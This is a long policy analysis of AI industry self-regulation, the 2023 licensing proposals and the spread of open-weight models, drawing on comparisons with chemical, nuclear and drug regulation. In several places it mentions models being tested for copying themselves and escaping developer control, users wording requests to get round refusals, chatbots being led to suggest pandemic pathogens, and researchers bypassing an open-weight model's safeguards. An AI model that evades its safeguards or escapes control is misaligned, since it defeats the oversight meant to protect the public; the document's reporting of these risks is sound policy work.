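The chemical industry had much the same motive as the nuclear utilities. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and by 1990 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of chemical companies, down from 30% a decade earlier. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association made a programme called Responsible Care a condition of membership. The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices, ranging from preventing pollution to dealing with nearby communities.

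The codes set out what companies had to do but not the results they had to achieve. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but chose its own target. It also assessed its own progress each year, and no outsider had to verify the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company but by 2000 had never done so for breaking the codes.

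*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a 2000 paper by the management scholars King and Lenox, tested whether that was enough. This was possible because American factories have to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government. The paper used data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. Of those companies, 130 were in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

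Some chemicals are far more dangerous than others, so King and Lenox weighted each one by its toxicity before adding up a plant's releases:

E = Σ (w × e)

Here e is the number of pounds of a chemical that the plant released in a year, and w is the chemical's weighting factor, which is 1 divided by the spill size, in pounds, that requires an emergency response. That size is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol.

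Big plants also release more than small ones, so for each branch of the industry and each year, King and Lenox estimated the emissions to expect from a plant of a given size and scored every plant by how far it was above or below that estimate. They combined the scores by company and compared members' yearly improvement with that of non-members, allowing for differences such as size, public visibility and how dirty the company was to begin with.

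Members did not improve faster than non-members, and in the main comparison they improved more slowly. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but that test had little power to detect one because it relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members also tended to be dirtier than other companies in their branch, much as Edelman found with websites that carried the TRUSTe seal.

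The study is only a partial test of the programme. Industry-wide emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, and King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have helped by drawing attention to the companies outside it. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully at the start. The study measured toxic releases, while the codes also covered accidents and workers' safety.

The industry later tightened the programme. *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (The Duke Chronicle, 2002) reports that the industry responded to the research by saying it had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. King wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that a federal report had credited the study with a direct role in improving Responsible Care.

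### What the better schemes had in common

Cusumano and colleagues concluded that companies take self-regulation seriously when they can bear its cost and expect a law without it. Their sample was small, and they picked cases that looked instructive, so this is a pattern more than a proven rule. Tobacco advertising fits the pattern. In the 1960s the big cigarette companies adopted their trade body's advice not to sponsor programmes for young audiences, but the average teenager still saw more than 100 cigarette advertisements a month. The companies would not accept lower cigarette sales, and Congress banned broadcast cigarette advertisements from 1971.

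Companies have a reason to care about each other's conduct when their shared reputation is threatened. Nash found that trade associations imposed environmental codes only in industries the public considered untrustworthy or unsafe. But members can value that reputation very differently. The large chemical companies had well-known names to protect, while many small ones had little to lose.

Self-regulation also works better when everyone can agree on what counts as a violation. Social media companies, which did badly on privacy and disinformation, cooperated better on terrorist propaganda. Under threat of European legislation, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube built a shared database of digital fingerprints of terrorist images and videos, so that each could block files the others had found. They began with groups on a United Nations sanctions list, so they did not have to argue over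 definitions. Human rights groups still complained that outsiders could not see what the database contained.

Someone also has to check whether companies follow the rules and be able to punish those that don't. A trade association is badly placed to do either, partly because competition law limits the penalties that rivals can impose on one another. King and Lenox therefore proposed using "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and have no stake in the result.

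| Scheme | Threat of law | Shared reputation | Measurable conduct | Power to exclude | Outside checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film and game ratings | Strong at first | Strong | Age checks more than ratings | Cinemas, shops, console makers | FTC tests of age checks |
| Card security | Weak | Partial | Mostly | Card networks | Paid assessors, for large merchants |
| INPO | Strong | Strong | Strong | NRC can close a plant | Other utilities' staff and the NRC |
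| FINRA | Law already applies | Partial | Mostly | FINRA, under the SEC | SEC |
| Responsible Care, 1990s | Moderate | Strong for large firms | Emissions, but no targets | Never used | None required |
| AI companies, 2023 | Uncertain | Partial | Weak | None | Little |

In 2023 AI companies faced a likely law in the European Union, which was negotiating its AI Act, and a much less certain one in the United States. Their reputations were partly linked, since a disaster at one laboratory would have led regulators to crack down on the rest. Agreement was also easier because there were few companies at the frontier. But they had not had an accident like Three Mile Island, and they competed for customers far more directly than nuclear utilities did.

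Safety was harder to measure in AI than in nuclear power, where INPO can count emergency shutdowns. AI developers had no agreed test of whether a model was safe to release, and no industry body could stop a release. The companies supplying computing power came closest to the role of the card networks, because they could in principle have refused to serve a reckless developer. But the big cloud companies had their own stakes in AI, which would have made it hard for them to be impartial.

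The film ratings comparison appeared in July 2023, when seven AI companies made voluntary commitments at the White House. In Fox Business' *Can AI companies be trusted to self-regulate under White House rules?*, Pete Erickson, head of the technology events company Modev, compared the commitments to film ratings and predicted that legislation would push industry to set its own standards. Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, welcomed the commitments as a stopgap while Congress worked on a law. Arijit Sengupta, head of the AI company Aible, objected that large companies can easily promise procedures that small ones cannot afford.

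Erickson was right that the film and AI arrangements were both voluntary and that both industries hoped to avoid stricter laws. But film raters see a film before the public does, and cinemas act on the rating. The AI companies had no common board to examine models before release, and no distributor had agreed to refuse unexamined ones.

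## Licensing: the proposals of 2023 and the case against them

In May 2023 the head of OpenAI asked American senators to require a licence for the most powerful AI models, as the law does for nuclear reactors.

### The Senate hearing of 16 May 2023

Sam Altman made the request to a Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), published by the news site Tech Policy Press, records the session. Altman testified with Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University, and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to plead for regulation.

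The senators argued from Congress's record on social media. Durbin said Congress had treated online platforms as a new industry that needed breathing space and had shielded them from liability. He was unhappy with the results, which included child exploitation, cyberbullying and online drug sales. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, said Congress had "failed to meet the moment on social media" and now had to act before the risks of AI became real. Lindsey Graham described a mother who tells a social media company three times that someone is using its app to bully her child, gets no response, and cannot sue after the child's suicide.

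This history supports early action more than it supports licences. The harms on the senators' list came mostly from what users did and from the liability shield in Section 230, and a licence for a social network might not have prevented them. Altman also resisted the comparison. A chatbot answers one person at a time, and OpenAI made money from subscriptions and fees, so it had less reason than an advertising business to keep people on their screens. But Altman would not rule out carrying advertisements in the future when asked.

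Altman proposed a new agency that would license any AI project above a certain level of capability and could withdraw the licence. A model would have to pass specific safety tests before release, for example on whether it could copy itself and escape its developer's control. Experts independent of both the company and the agency would audit the results.

Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the threshold for a licence would fall. Altman said the easiest measure was the amount of computing that went into a model, though the agency would have to move the threshold as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred to base it on what a model could do, such as change people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. Smaller companies, researchers and open-source developers below the threshold would face lighter rules. Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licence was meant for systems approaching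 artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, and not for what models could do at the time.

Marcus wanted something broader and sooner, modelled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a new medicine can go on sale in the United States. A developer would have to make a safety case, a reasoned argument that a product's benefits outweigh its harms, and outside scientists would review it before the product reached about 100 million people. The agency would keep monitoring products after release and could recall them. Marcus had turned to policy that February because of Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which had advised a journalist to get divorced. Microsoft had withdrawn an earlier chatbot, Tay, and Meta had withdrawn its model Galactica after similar trouble, but Microsoft kept Sydney available. Marcus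 also thought competition with Microsoft over search had pushed Google's parent company to rush out products and give less weight to safety.

Montgomery asked Congress to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself, an approach IBM calls "precision regulation". The law would define high-risk uses, such as those affecting elections, and set the strictest rules for them. Companies would have to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system and, for risky uses, assess its effects and test it for bias. Montgomery thought existing regulators could do most of this. When Graham pressed her, she conceded that some tools might need a licence.

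IBM's approach had the advantage of building on existing laws. A bank that discriminates in lending breaks the law whether a person or a program made the decision. Senator Chris Coons objected that the existing regulators lacked money and legal powers. Hirono saw a deeper problem in that the same model can write a joke or help with election fraud. A regulator that sorts AI by use has no obvious category for a model with thousands of uses, and nobody to hold to account when the user is a criminal.

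### How the licences would have worked

Microsoft published its own blueprint later that month. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) reports that it called for licences for both large models and the data centres that host them. Microsoft compared its proposed rules to the safeguards that banks apply against fraud and terrorism. Licensing data centres would give a regulator a second way to find large models, because a developer that doesn't disclose a model still has to run it on somebody's chips. It would probably also have made the big cloud companies, including Microsoft, responsible for monitoring customers who were sometimes their rivals.

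The most detailed design came that July from Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*. The 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as academics and think-tank researchers, and they wrote for themselves, not their employers. They were concerned with general-purpose models that could become dangerous enough to threaten public safety, for instance by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. They gave three reasons why such models need rules of their own:

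- **Unexpected capabilities.** Larger models improve fairly smoothly overall, but particular skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Persian, have sometimes appeared quite suddenly. (Researchers dispute how real these jumps are.) Users also find new abilities after release, as when they discovered that telling a model to reason step by step made it better at solving problems.
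- **Unreliable safeguards.** Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and users keep finding wordings that get round the refusals.
- **Rapid spread.** Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars, but running a finished one is vastly cheaper. Anyone who steals or copies a model can therefore misuse it without the means to build one.

These reasons also answer IBM's argument. If nobody knows in advance what a model can do or who will get hold of it, rules for hospitals, banks and other known users will miss some of the worst cases.

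Anderljung and colleagues proposed building the system in stages. Experts from industry, universities and consumer groups would first write safety standards. Governments would then require developers to report on their models, and would protect employees who disclosed dangers. The last stage was enforcement. The mildest option was voluntary certification. A stronger one was a supervisory authority that could investigate, fine and publicly name companies or bar them from the market, and the strongest was licensing.

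The standards would have required a developer to test each model for dangerous capabilities, check how reliably it could control the model, and let outside experts try to break the safeguards. How the model could be released would depend on the results. A company could freely release a chatbot that answered elementary-school biology questions. If the tests were inconclusive, it would release the model under close watch, perhaps for a year. A model that could help design vaccines but also predict which pathogens would evade them would need strong safeguards, such as checks on who was using it. A developer should not release a model that could design a new pathogen and order its manufacture, and should consider deleting it. Developers would repeat a lighter version of the tests every few months in case users had found new abilities.

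The licence could apply at two points. A deployment licence would work like drug approval, with the developer showing that a model met the standards before releasing it widely. A development licence would be required earlier, before training, because a model can pose risks without being widely released. Developers use models internally and show them to paid testers before launch, thieves can steal them during that time, and some companies may never release their best model. To get a development licence, a company might have to protect its models against theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before each training run. American law already regulates some other work at this early stage. It requires a special certificate to fly an experimental aircraft and makes most holders of certain dangerous germs and toxins register with the government and accept inspections.

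"Frontier AI Regulation" called self-regulation an important first step. Voluntary schemes could show which standards worked and train the auditors that a legal system would later need. But the paper expected self-regulation to fall short, since standards only help if companies comply, and a voluntary scheme gives no public authority the power to punish those that don't. The argument was quite brief, and the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme would have been a good example to include, since its members cut their toxic emissions no faster than other companies.

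They also thought that licensing the models of 2023 might burden developers out of proportion to the danger, and that only the riskiest activities would ever justify licences. They advised governments to start by investing in standards, testing methods and expert staff.

In September 2023 Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, published a framework for a law. An independent oversight body would have licensed companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models or used AI in high-risk situations. To qualify, a company would have had to register information about its models, test them before deployment, manage their risks and training data, and report harmful incidents. The body could have audited licence holders, and separate clauses dealt with liability. The framework covered both the powerful models that concerned Altman and the risky uses that concerned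 Montgomery, so it would have required far more licences than either plan alone.

Graham and Elizabeth Warren had already introduced a bill in July that would license dominant platforms, with dominance judged by sales and monthly users. Guha and colleagues point out that a test based on existing market power would have missed OpenAI, which was fairly obscure until it released ChatGPT.

### Could anyone enforce a licence?

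The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published an early objection in June 2023, in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They compared licensing to efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. A malicious developer will not apply for a licence, so the authorities would have to find unlicensed training runs, most likely by making data centres report customers who use a lot of computing power.

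That works only while dangerous models need a great deal of computing. Kapoor and Narayanan noted that the cost of training an image-recognition program to a given standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. At the same rate, a training run costing $100 million would cost about $2.3 million seven years later. Their other example was Falcon, then one of the most capable open-source language models, which trained on 384 Nvidia chips for 60 days:

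384 chips × 60 days × 24 hours = 552,960 chip-hours

Amazon rented such chips for between $1.44 and $4.10 an hour, which puts the cost between about $0.8 million and $2.3 million. Kapoor and Narayanan's estimate of under $1 million assumes an hourly price near the bottom of Amazon's range. A great many companies could afford even the higher figure. Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that licensing would work for a few years at most, after which there would be too many capable developers to police.

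Training a model of a given ability becomes cheaper over time, which is a serious problem for licensing. The most advanced models were meanwhile becoming more expensive, as the jump in training costs from GPT-3 to PaLM showed, so falling costs do not mean that everyone catches up with the leaders. A threshold that rose with the leading models could continue to cover a handful of companies. But a model that can help someone make a weapon remains just as dangerous when a hundred companies can afford to train it. To keep covering such models, the agency would have to lower its threshold and watch many more data centres, including foreign ones. Published models make this harder still, since people can copy them without training anything.

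A delay of a few years could still be useful, because other precautions take time to put in place. Anderljung and colleagues, for example, wanted companies that make DNA to screen their orders for dangerous sequences. A licence would be more useful as a way to gain time for such measures than as a permanent barrier.

Kapoor and Narayanan also argued that licensing would concentrate the industry. If only a few companies were allowed to build the best models, thousands of apps would depend on the same models and share their security flaws. A job applicant rejected by one employer's AI might be rejected by every employer using the same model. Those companies would also have great influence over what people could say through AI and what opinions they heard from it.

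Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, replied that it is very hard for both complaints to be true, because a licence that nobody can enforce should not stifle competition. He allowed for one exception, a rule that holds back many developers but not enough of them to make the world safer.

That exception matters because a licence affects honest and dishonest developers differently. A start-up with investors, offices and paying customers will obey the law or close down, while a criminal group or a foreign laboratory may ignore it. Radio licensing has worked this way for decades, keeping new competitors off the air without stopping pirate broadcasters. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American broadcasting and telecoms regulator, from 2013 to 2017, described this in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024).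 The FCC oversees more than three million licences to use the airwaves and sends out vehicles with direction-finding equipment to catch people broadcasting without one. It once traced a pirate station to a laptop and a cheap transmitter in a Brooklyn attic.

The two complaints can also be true at different times. A licence could keep out new companies in its early years, when training is expensive, and later fail to stop anyone because training has become cheap.

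Mowshowitz's point does refute the claim that a licence would both wreck competition and have no effect on safety. Keeping most law-abiding companies out of the most dangerous work reduces the number of places where an accident or a theft can happen. Whether that is enough depends on how much harm one violator could do. Pirate radio stations are tolerable because they are weak and local, but even one unlicensed model that can help start an epidemic would not be.

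### What would the regulator test?

Even if every developer applied for a licence, the agency would still have to decide who gets one. Guha and colleagues, a group of lawyers and computer scientists mostly at Stanford, doubted that it could. Tests before sale work best when they imitate how people use a product. Crash tests, for example, copy common road accidents. But a model like GPT-4 has no single purpose, and its developer does not know most of the ways customers will use it.

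This objection is stronger against Marcus's broad safety case than against the narrower tests that Altman and Anderljung and colleagues had in mind. A tester can check whether a model helps people build weapons without knowing who else will use it or for what. But Anderljung and colleagues said the available tests were at an early stage. They also warned that nobody can test for every possible ability, and that a model may behave differently in a test than in use. A pass would have shown only that testers had not found a danger, not that the model was safe.

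Updates would also make licensing difficult. An approved drug keeps the same formula, but developers often revise a model after release to fix faults or add abilities, and a revision can create new weaknesses. The agency would have to decide which changes needed a new licence. If it required one for every change, developers might delay safety fixes. If it let most changes through, the version in use could soon differ from the one it had approved.

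The FDA already faces this problem with medical software. It had approved 950 medical devices that use AI by August 2024, and the number approved each year rose from 64 in 2018 to 221 in 2023. Guha and colleagues describe its attempted compromise, in which a manufacturer says in advance what it plans to change and the original approval covers those updates. The approval does not extend to a different group of patients, because a program trained on one population may do worse on another. The FDA's record shows that a public agency can learn to license AI when each product has a defined medical purpose, but it is much weaker evidence about general-purpose models.

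The FDA's history also shows how speed can conflict with care. Its median review of a new drug took 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992. By 2018 the median for standard applications was 10.1 months, but researchers found that reviews may have become faster partly because the agency accepted less evidence. Altman said OpenAI spent well over six months testing GPT-4 between training and release. Even a 10-month review would have delayed the release considerably longer, unless the regulator had reviewed the model while OpenAI was testing it.

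Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell examined the drug comparison in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) and found it weak in several ways. The product is hard to define, nobody can reliably estimate the probability of the worst harms, and many different parties are involved in building and using a model. They still thought that better tests and experience with milder rules could make approval more workable.

Guha and colleagues also asked whether licensing models would address the danger that prompted the proposal. Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had reportedly got chatbots to suggest, within an hour, four pathogens that could cause a pandemic and ways to obtain them. Guha and colleagues found broadly similar pointers on Wikipedia and suggested that tighter control of laboratories and suppliers might do more good. Their comparison covered the chatbots of 2023, so it doesn't show what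 later models add. But a regulator should still measure how much a model adds to what people can already do with a library and a search engine, and Anderljung and colleagues agreed.

### Who would gain from a licence?

Many critics suspected that OpenAI wanted licensing because it would keep competitors out. Marcus and Hawley both raised regulatory capture at the hearing. Marcus warned that rules might give the appearance of action while imposing costs that only big companies could bear. Hawley thought that agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they regulate, and preferred to let injured people sue. Kapoor and Narayanan saw the lobbying for licences as already a form of capture, and argued that its success would let companies dismiss their critics as uninformed outsiders.

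Altman's proposal could be suspected of serving OpenAI's interests. Altman said the licence was not meant for the models of the day, so the rule would have placed little burden on OpenAI at first. A later challenger would have had to deal with the agency before reaching the frontier, by which time OpenAI would have had years of practice with regulators. But Altman also told the senators that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and that small companies needed protection from it. Marcus, the industry's sharpest critic in the room, thought Altman's fears about the technology were sincere.

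Motives matter less than the effects of a licence once it exists, and experience in other industries gives cause for concern. Wheeler saw broadcasters use the wealth from their licences to weaken the public duties attached to them, such as fairness and diversity of voices. In medicine, research links lobbying by doctors' groups to a higher chance that a state will require licences in health care. Drug approval comes with very high entry costs. One estimate, based on 63 products approved between 2009 and 2018, put the median cost of bringing a new medicine to market at $1.1 billion, though most of that is research spending, some of which companies would need anyway.

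Studies of newly licensed health professions, however, have found that the quality of care improved. The fair comparison for licensing is the system of 2023, in which AI companies wrote all of their own rules. A captured agency might write equally lenient rules, but it could also keep newcomers out of the market, which a voluntary scheme cannot do to companies that never join.

Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that regulation can strengthen the companies already in the lead. They suggested subsidizing compliance for small developers, making former regulators wait before working for companies they had overseen, and involving a wide range of interest groups in writing the rules. These are sensible precautions, but the agency would still depend on the companies for much of its knowledge, which is the main source of regulatory capture.

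Altman had proposed standards, an agency and a licence. Wheeler called this "two-thirds of the right idea" and wanted to drop the licence. Under his proposal, a new agency would bring together government, companies and the public to agree on acceptable effects of AI, then enforce those standards against every provider, large or small. His favourite example was Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy that gave off a weak radio signal. The FCC limited how much interference Elmo could cause but did not tell the manufacturer how to design it.

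This would avoid privileging a few companies and would cover the smaller models that Altman's threshold left out. It suits fraud and discrimination, where an agency can punish offenders and deter others, but it suits Anderljung's cases less well because nobody can recall a stolen model. Elmo is also an awkward example for an opponent of licensing, since the toy had to meet the FCC's criteria and carried a certification seal. Requiring an official to confirm that a product meets a standard before it is sold is close to requiring a deployment licence.

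### Would a licence survive in court?

The First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, would be another obstacle to licensing in the United States. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how courts might treat a law requiring companies to get government approval before training or releasing a model. Mark and Scher both favour restrictions, and Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of catastrophe from AI, so their optimism about how courts would treat such a law calls for some caution.

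In the closest case, Daniel Bernstein needed a government licence under the arms export rules to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he wrote in the 1990s. A federal district court agreed with him that its source code, the text that programmers write and read, was speech. On appeal, the judges distinguished source code from object code, the version that only a machine reads. The case never reached the Supreme Court, so the question remains open.

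Mark and Scher apply the same distinction to AI. Engineers read and discuss the code that trains a model, so courts would probably protect it. A model's parameters are billions or trillions of numbers that people cannot read as an argument, so courts would probably treat them more like object code. A rule against releasing a dangerous set of parameters would then be easier to defend in court than a rule against publishing the method behind it. What people write with a model's help would probably count as their own speech.

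Even if speech rights did apply, Mark and Scher expect courts to allow a licensing system with proper procedures. They see a greater obstacle in administrative law. Under the major questions doctrine, a federal agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance, so Congress would have to pass a new law before any existing agency could license AI. The agency would then have to make its rules through procedures that may be too slow to keep up with the technology. If it skipped steps, companies could challenge the rules in court.

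### What licensing assumed about companies and the state

A licence would have replaced trust in companies' promises with a legal duty, but the agency would still have relied on the companies for information. Developers would have had to declare their large training runs, test their models honestly and report unwelcome results. They would also have had to be able to find the dangers, which Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at the leading laboratories, said developers often could not do. An agency would have faced the same gaps in the science. Its main advantage would have been that, with no product to launch, it could wait for better evidence.

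Licensing would have required even more of the state. Congress would have had to pass a major technology law, and it had never passed the general privacy law that the FTC requested in 2000. The main American and European AI statutes that followed did not require licences. The licensing agency would also have had to compete for scientists with the richest companies in the world. Blumenthal, who had spent twenty years as Connecticut's attorney general, told the witnesses that Congress could create ten new agencies, but their companies would still "run circles around 'em" if the agencies lacked money and expertise. Senator John Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules himself. Altman said that he loved his current job and offered to recommend other people.

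Finally, the agency would have had to be willing to say no. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had full power over the Peach Bottom plant but did not order its shutdown until more than two years after the industry's own inspectors had found serious trouble. An AI agency would have faced a harder decision, often having to stop a popular product before anything had gone wrong, while companies and senators warned that China was catching up.

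## Open models: could rules for a few large companies work?

A licensing agency can turn down a company, but it cannot control people who have already downloaded a model. Two weeks after Altman's Senate testimony, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Jim Waldo argued in the online magazine Slate that it was too late to control AI by regulating a few large companies. Their article, *Big Tech Isn’t Prepared for A.I.’s Next Chapter* (Schneier and Waldo, 2023), was about LLaMA, the language model whose parameters had leaked from Meta that March.

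Programmers had started altering LLaMA immediately. According to Schneier and Waldo, they were getting results on home computers that were nearly as good as those of the huge models. Control was passing from Google and OpenAI to a scattered community of researchers and enthusiasts, many of whom were not trying to make money. No government could tell so many people in so many countries what to research. A government could regulate how people used AI, though only law-abiding people would comply, or it could offer incentives such as prizes and hackathons. Schneier and Waldo also saw drawbacks, since criminals would have the same access as everyone else and often nobody would be responsible for fixing a flaw.

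### The leak and the Google memo

Much of their evidence also appears in a leaked Google memo. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published it on 4 May for the consulting firm SemiAnalysis, under the title *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. Fortune (2023) named the memo's author as Luke Sernau, a senior Google engineer. A moat, in the investor Warren Buffett's sense, is a lasting advantage that protects a business from competitors. Sernau thought neither Google nor OpenAI had one, because customers would not pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good.

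In the memo's timeline, Meta launched LLaMA on 24 February 2023, publishing the code but not the parameters, which leaked on 3 March. By 12 March a programmer had the model running, very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi, a tiny hobbyist computer. A day later Stanford released Alpaca, a version trained to follow instructions, and another programmer showed how to do the same training within hours on one graphics card. By 18 March LLaMA ran at a practical speed on a MacBook.

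Schneier and Waldo wrote that, according to the memo, the open-source community had an overwhelming lead. Sernau did write that open source was "lapping us", but he was mostly describing speed and cost, and he said Google's models still had a slight edge in quality. Patel and Ahmad, who published the memo, disagreed with it.

### Why altering a model is cheap and making one is not

The programmers were fine-tuning LLaMA. Ordinary fine-tuning can adjust every parameter, and that takes a lot of memory, so most of them used a shortcut called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A language model keeps its parameters in large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W alone and learns a correction to it, which is the product of two much thinner matrices:

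W′ = W + B × A

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they hold 65,536 numbers, or 1/256 as many. People can also share the small correction separately from the model. Sernau put the cost of a typical correction at about $100.

Pre-training LLaMA was another matter. Meta's 2,048 chips ran for 21 days:

2,048 chips × 21 days × 24 hours = 1,032,192 chip-hours

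At the Amazon prices Kapoor and Narayanan used for Falcon, that comes to between $1.5 million and $4.2 million, at least 15,000 times the cost of the fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning mostly changes how a model uses what it learned in pre-training. Alpaca's developers taught LLaMA to follow instructions, but they could not have built LLaMA for $100. Vicuna, a $300 version of LLaMA from a group of universities, also learned from ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online, so it depended on two large companies, Meta and OpenAI. Schneier and Waldo's claim that people could now create models on a laptop was true only of altered copies of existing models. They came close to this point themselves when they wrote that open source "isn't very good at original innovations".

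### Howard's defence of openness, and the case against release

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, thought open models were worth protecting, whether or not anyone could stop them. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) was a reply that July to "Frontier AI Regulation", the licensing paper by Anderljung and colleagues.

Howard argued that the developer of a general-purpose model, like the maker of a computer or a pen, cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse it. A regulator that insists on such a guarantee will end up allowing the public only a narrow, supervised service such as ChatGPT, while the company's own staff keep access to the full model. If AI becomes as powerful as the advocates of licensing fear, those insiders will have an enormous advantage over everyone else, including the government that regulates them. Others will then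 try to steal the model or spend about $100 million to train their own. Howard expected this kind of regulation to concentrate power dangerously and do little to prevent misuse.

He preferred to let many people have the full models, because most people are not criminals and outside experts would find dangers that a single company missed. Governments would regulate high-risk uses, punish those who did harm, and protect the places where AI could do the most damage. For example, if a benchtop DNA printer could make a dangerous germ, securing every such printer would be hard, but easier than policing the world's computers.

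This argument about power is serious, and the licensing paper did not fully answer it, but the argument is weaker on misuse. Howard wrote that models cannot cause harm without being used, so developing one cannot be a harmful activity. But publishing a model makes it available to every possible user at once, and the publisher cannot withdraw it. The argument also holds only if defenders benefit at least as much as attackers and have time to act.

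The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the opposing case in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban a user, repair a weak safeguard or withdraw the model. Once anyone can download the parameters, the company permanently loses these options. Training a model to refuse harmful requests still helps a little, but people who have the parameters can often reverse that training easily. AISI also acknowledged the benefits of open models, which let users keep their data private and adapt the models to their own work. Some safety research, including AISI's own, needs the parameters.

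Tests of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, support AISI's point about safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, but anyone can download GLM-5.3 and repeat the tests on it.

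### Who makes open-weight models now

Companies, not hobbyists, have released the strongest open-weight models. *Open Language Models*, a Harvard guest lecture by Lambert (2026), includes a timeline of the important releases, and every one from LLaMA to GLM-5.3 came from a company. Meta and the French start-up Mistral led in 2023. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai have released most of the important models since, and OpenAI released one in August 2025. By December 2026 the best American open-weight model was Ergo, made by Amazon, one of the technology giants that Schneier and Waldo had expected open models to take power away from.

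The best open-weight models are also now too large to run on laptops. Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even when compressed to half a byte per parameter, as is common, it takes up 1,400 gigabytes, while the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA would need about 6.5. The prediction about small models was more accurate over a longer period. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year.

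An open-weight model is cheap to run even when it was expensive to make. AISI had several models attempt a simulated attack on a company's network. At advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far. Computing power for training is much less evenly spread. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity had gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China.

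So Schneier and Waldo were wrong that there were too many developers to regulate, at least near the frontier, where there are few enough open-weight developers to list on one page. These companies also decide when to release their models. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's parameters for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, and gave selected security partners access first. A regulator could have required a longer delay, but only a Chinese one, and Schneier and Waldo were right that development would spread across too many countries for any one government to control.

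### How far behind they are

A rule for the leading companies is useful only until someone outside the rule releases an equally capable model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones, using an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. For each open-weight model, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as high to when the open model's parameters were released. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95 and Ergo was 175.

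The gap between open-weight and closed models keeps growing until a better open-weight model is released. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its parameters were released on 4 November 2026. By 3 December, there was still no better open-weight model, and the gap had grown to 93 days. Kimi scored 337 that day, while the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Ergo scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

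The gap between open and closed models has been wider in cybersecurity. Lee and Barry (2026) measured it in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using a version of Epoch AI's capability index built from security tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April), while the best closed models had reached 171. They warned that some scores come from only a few tests.

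| Measured by | Field | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 3 months (best Chinese model), 6 months (best American) |
| AISI, most of 2025 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

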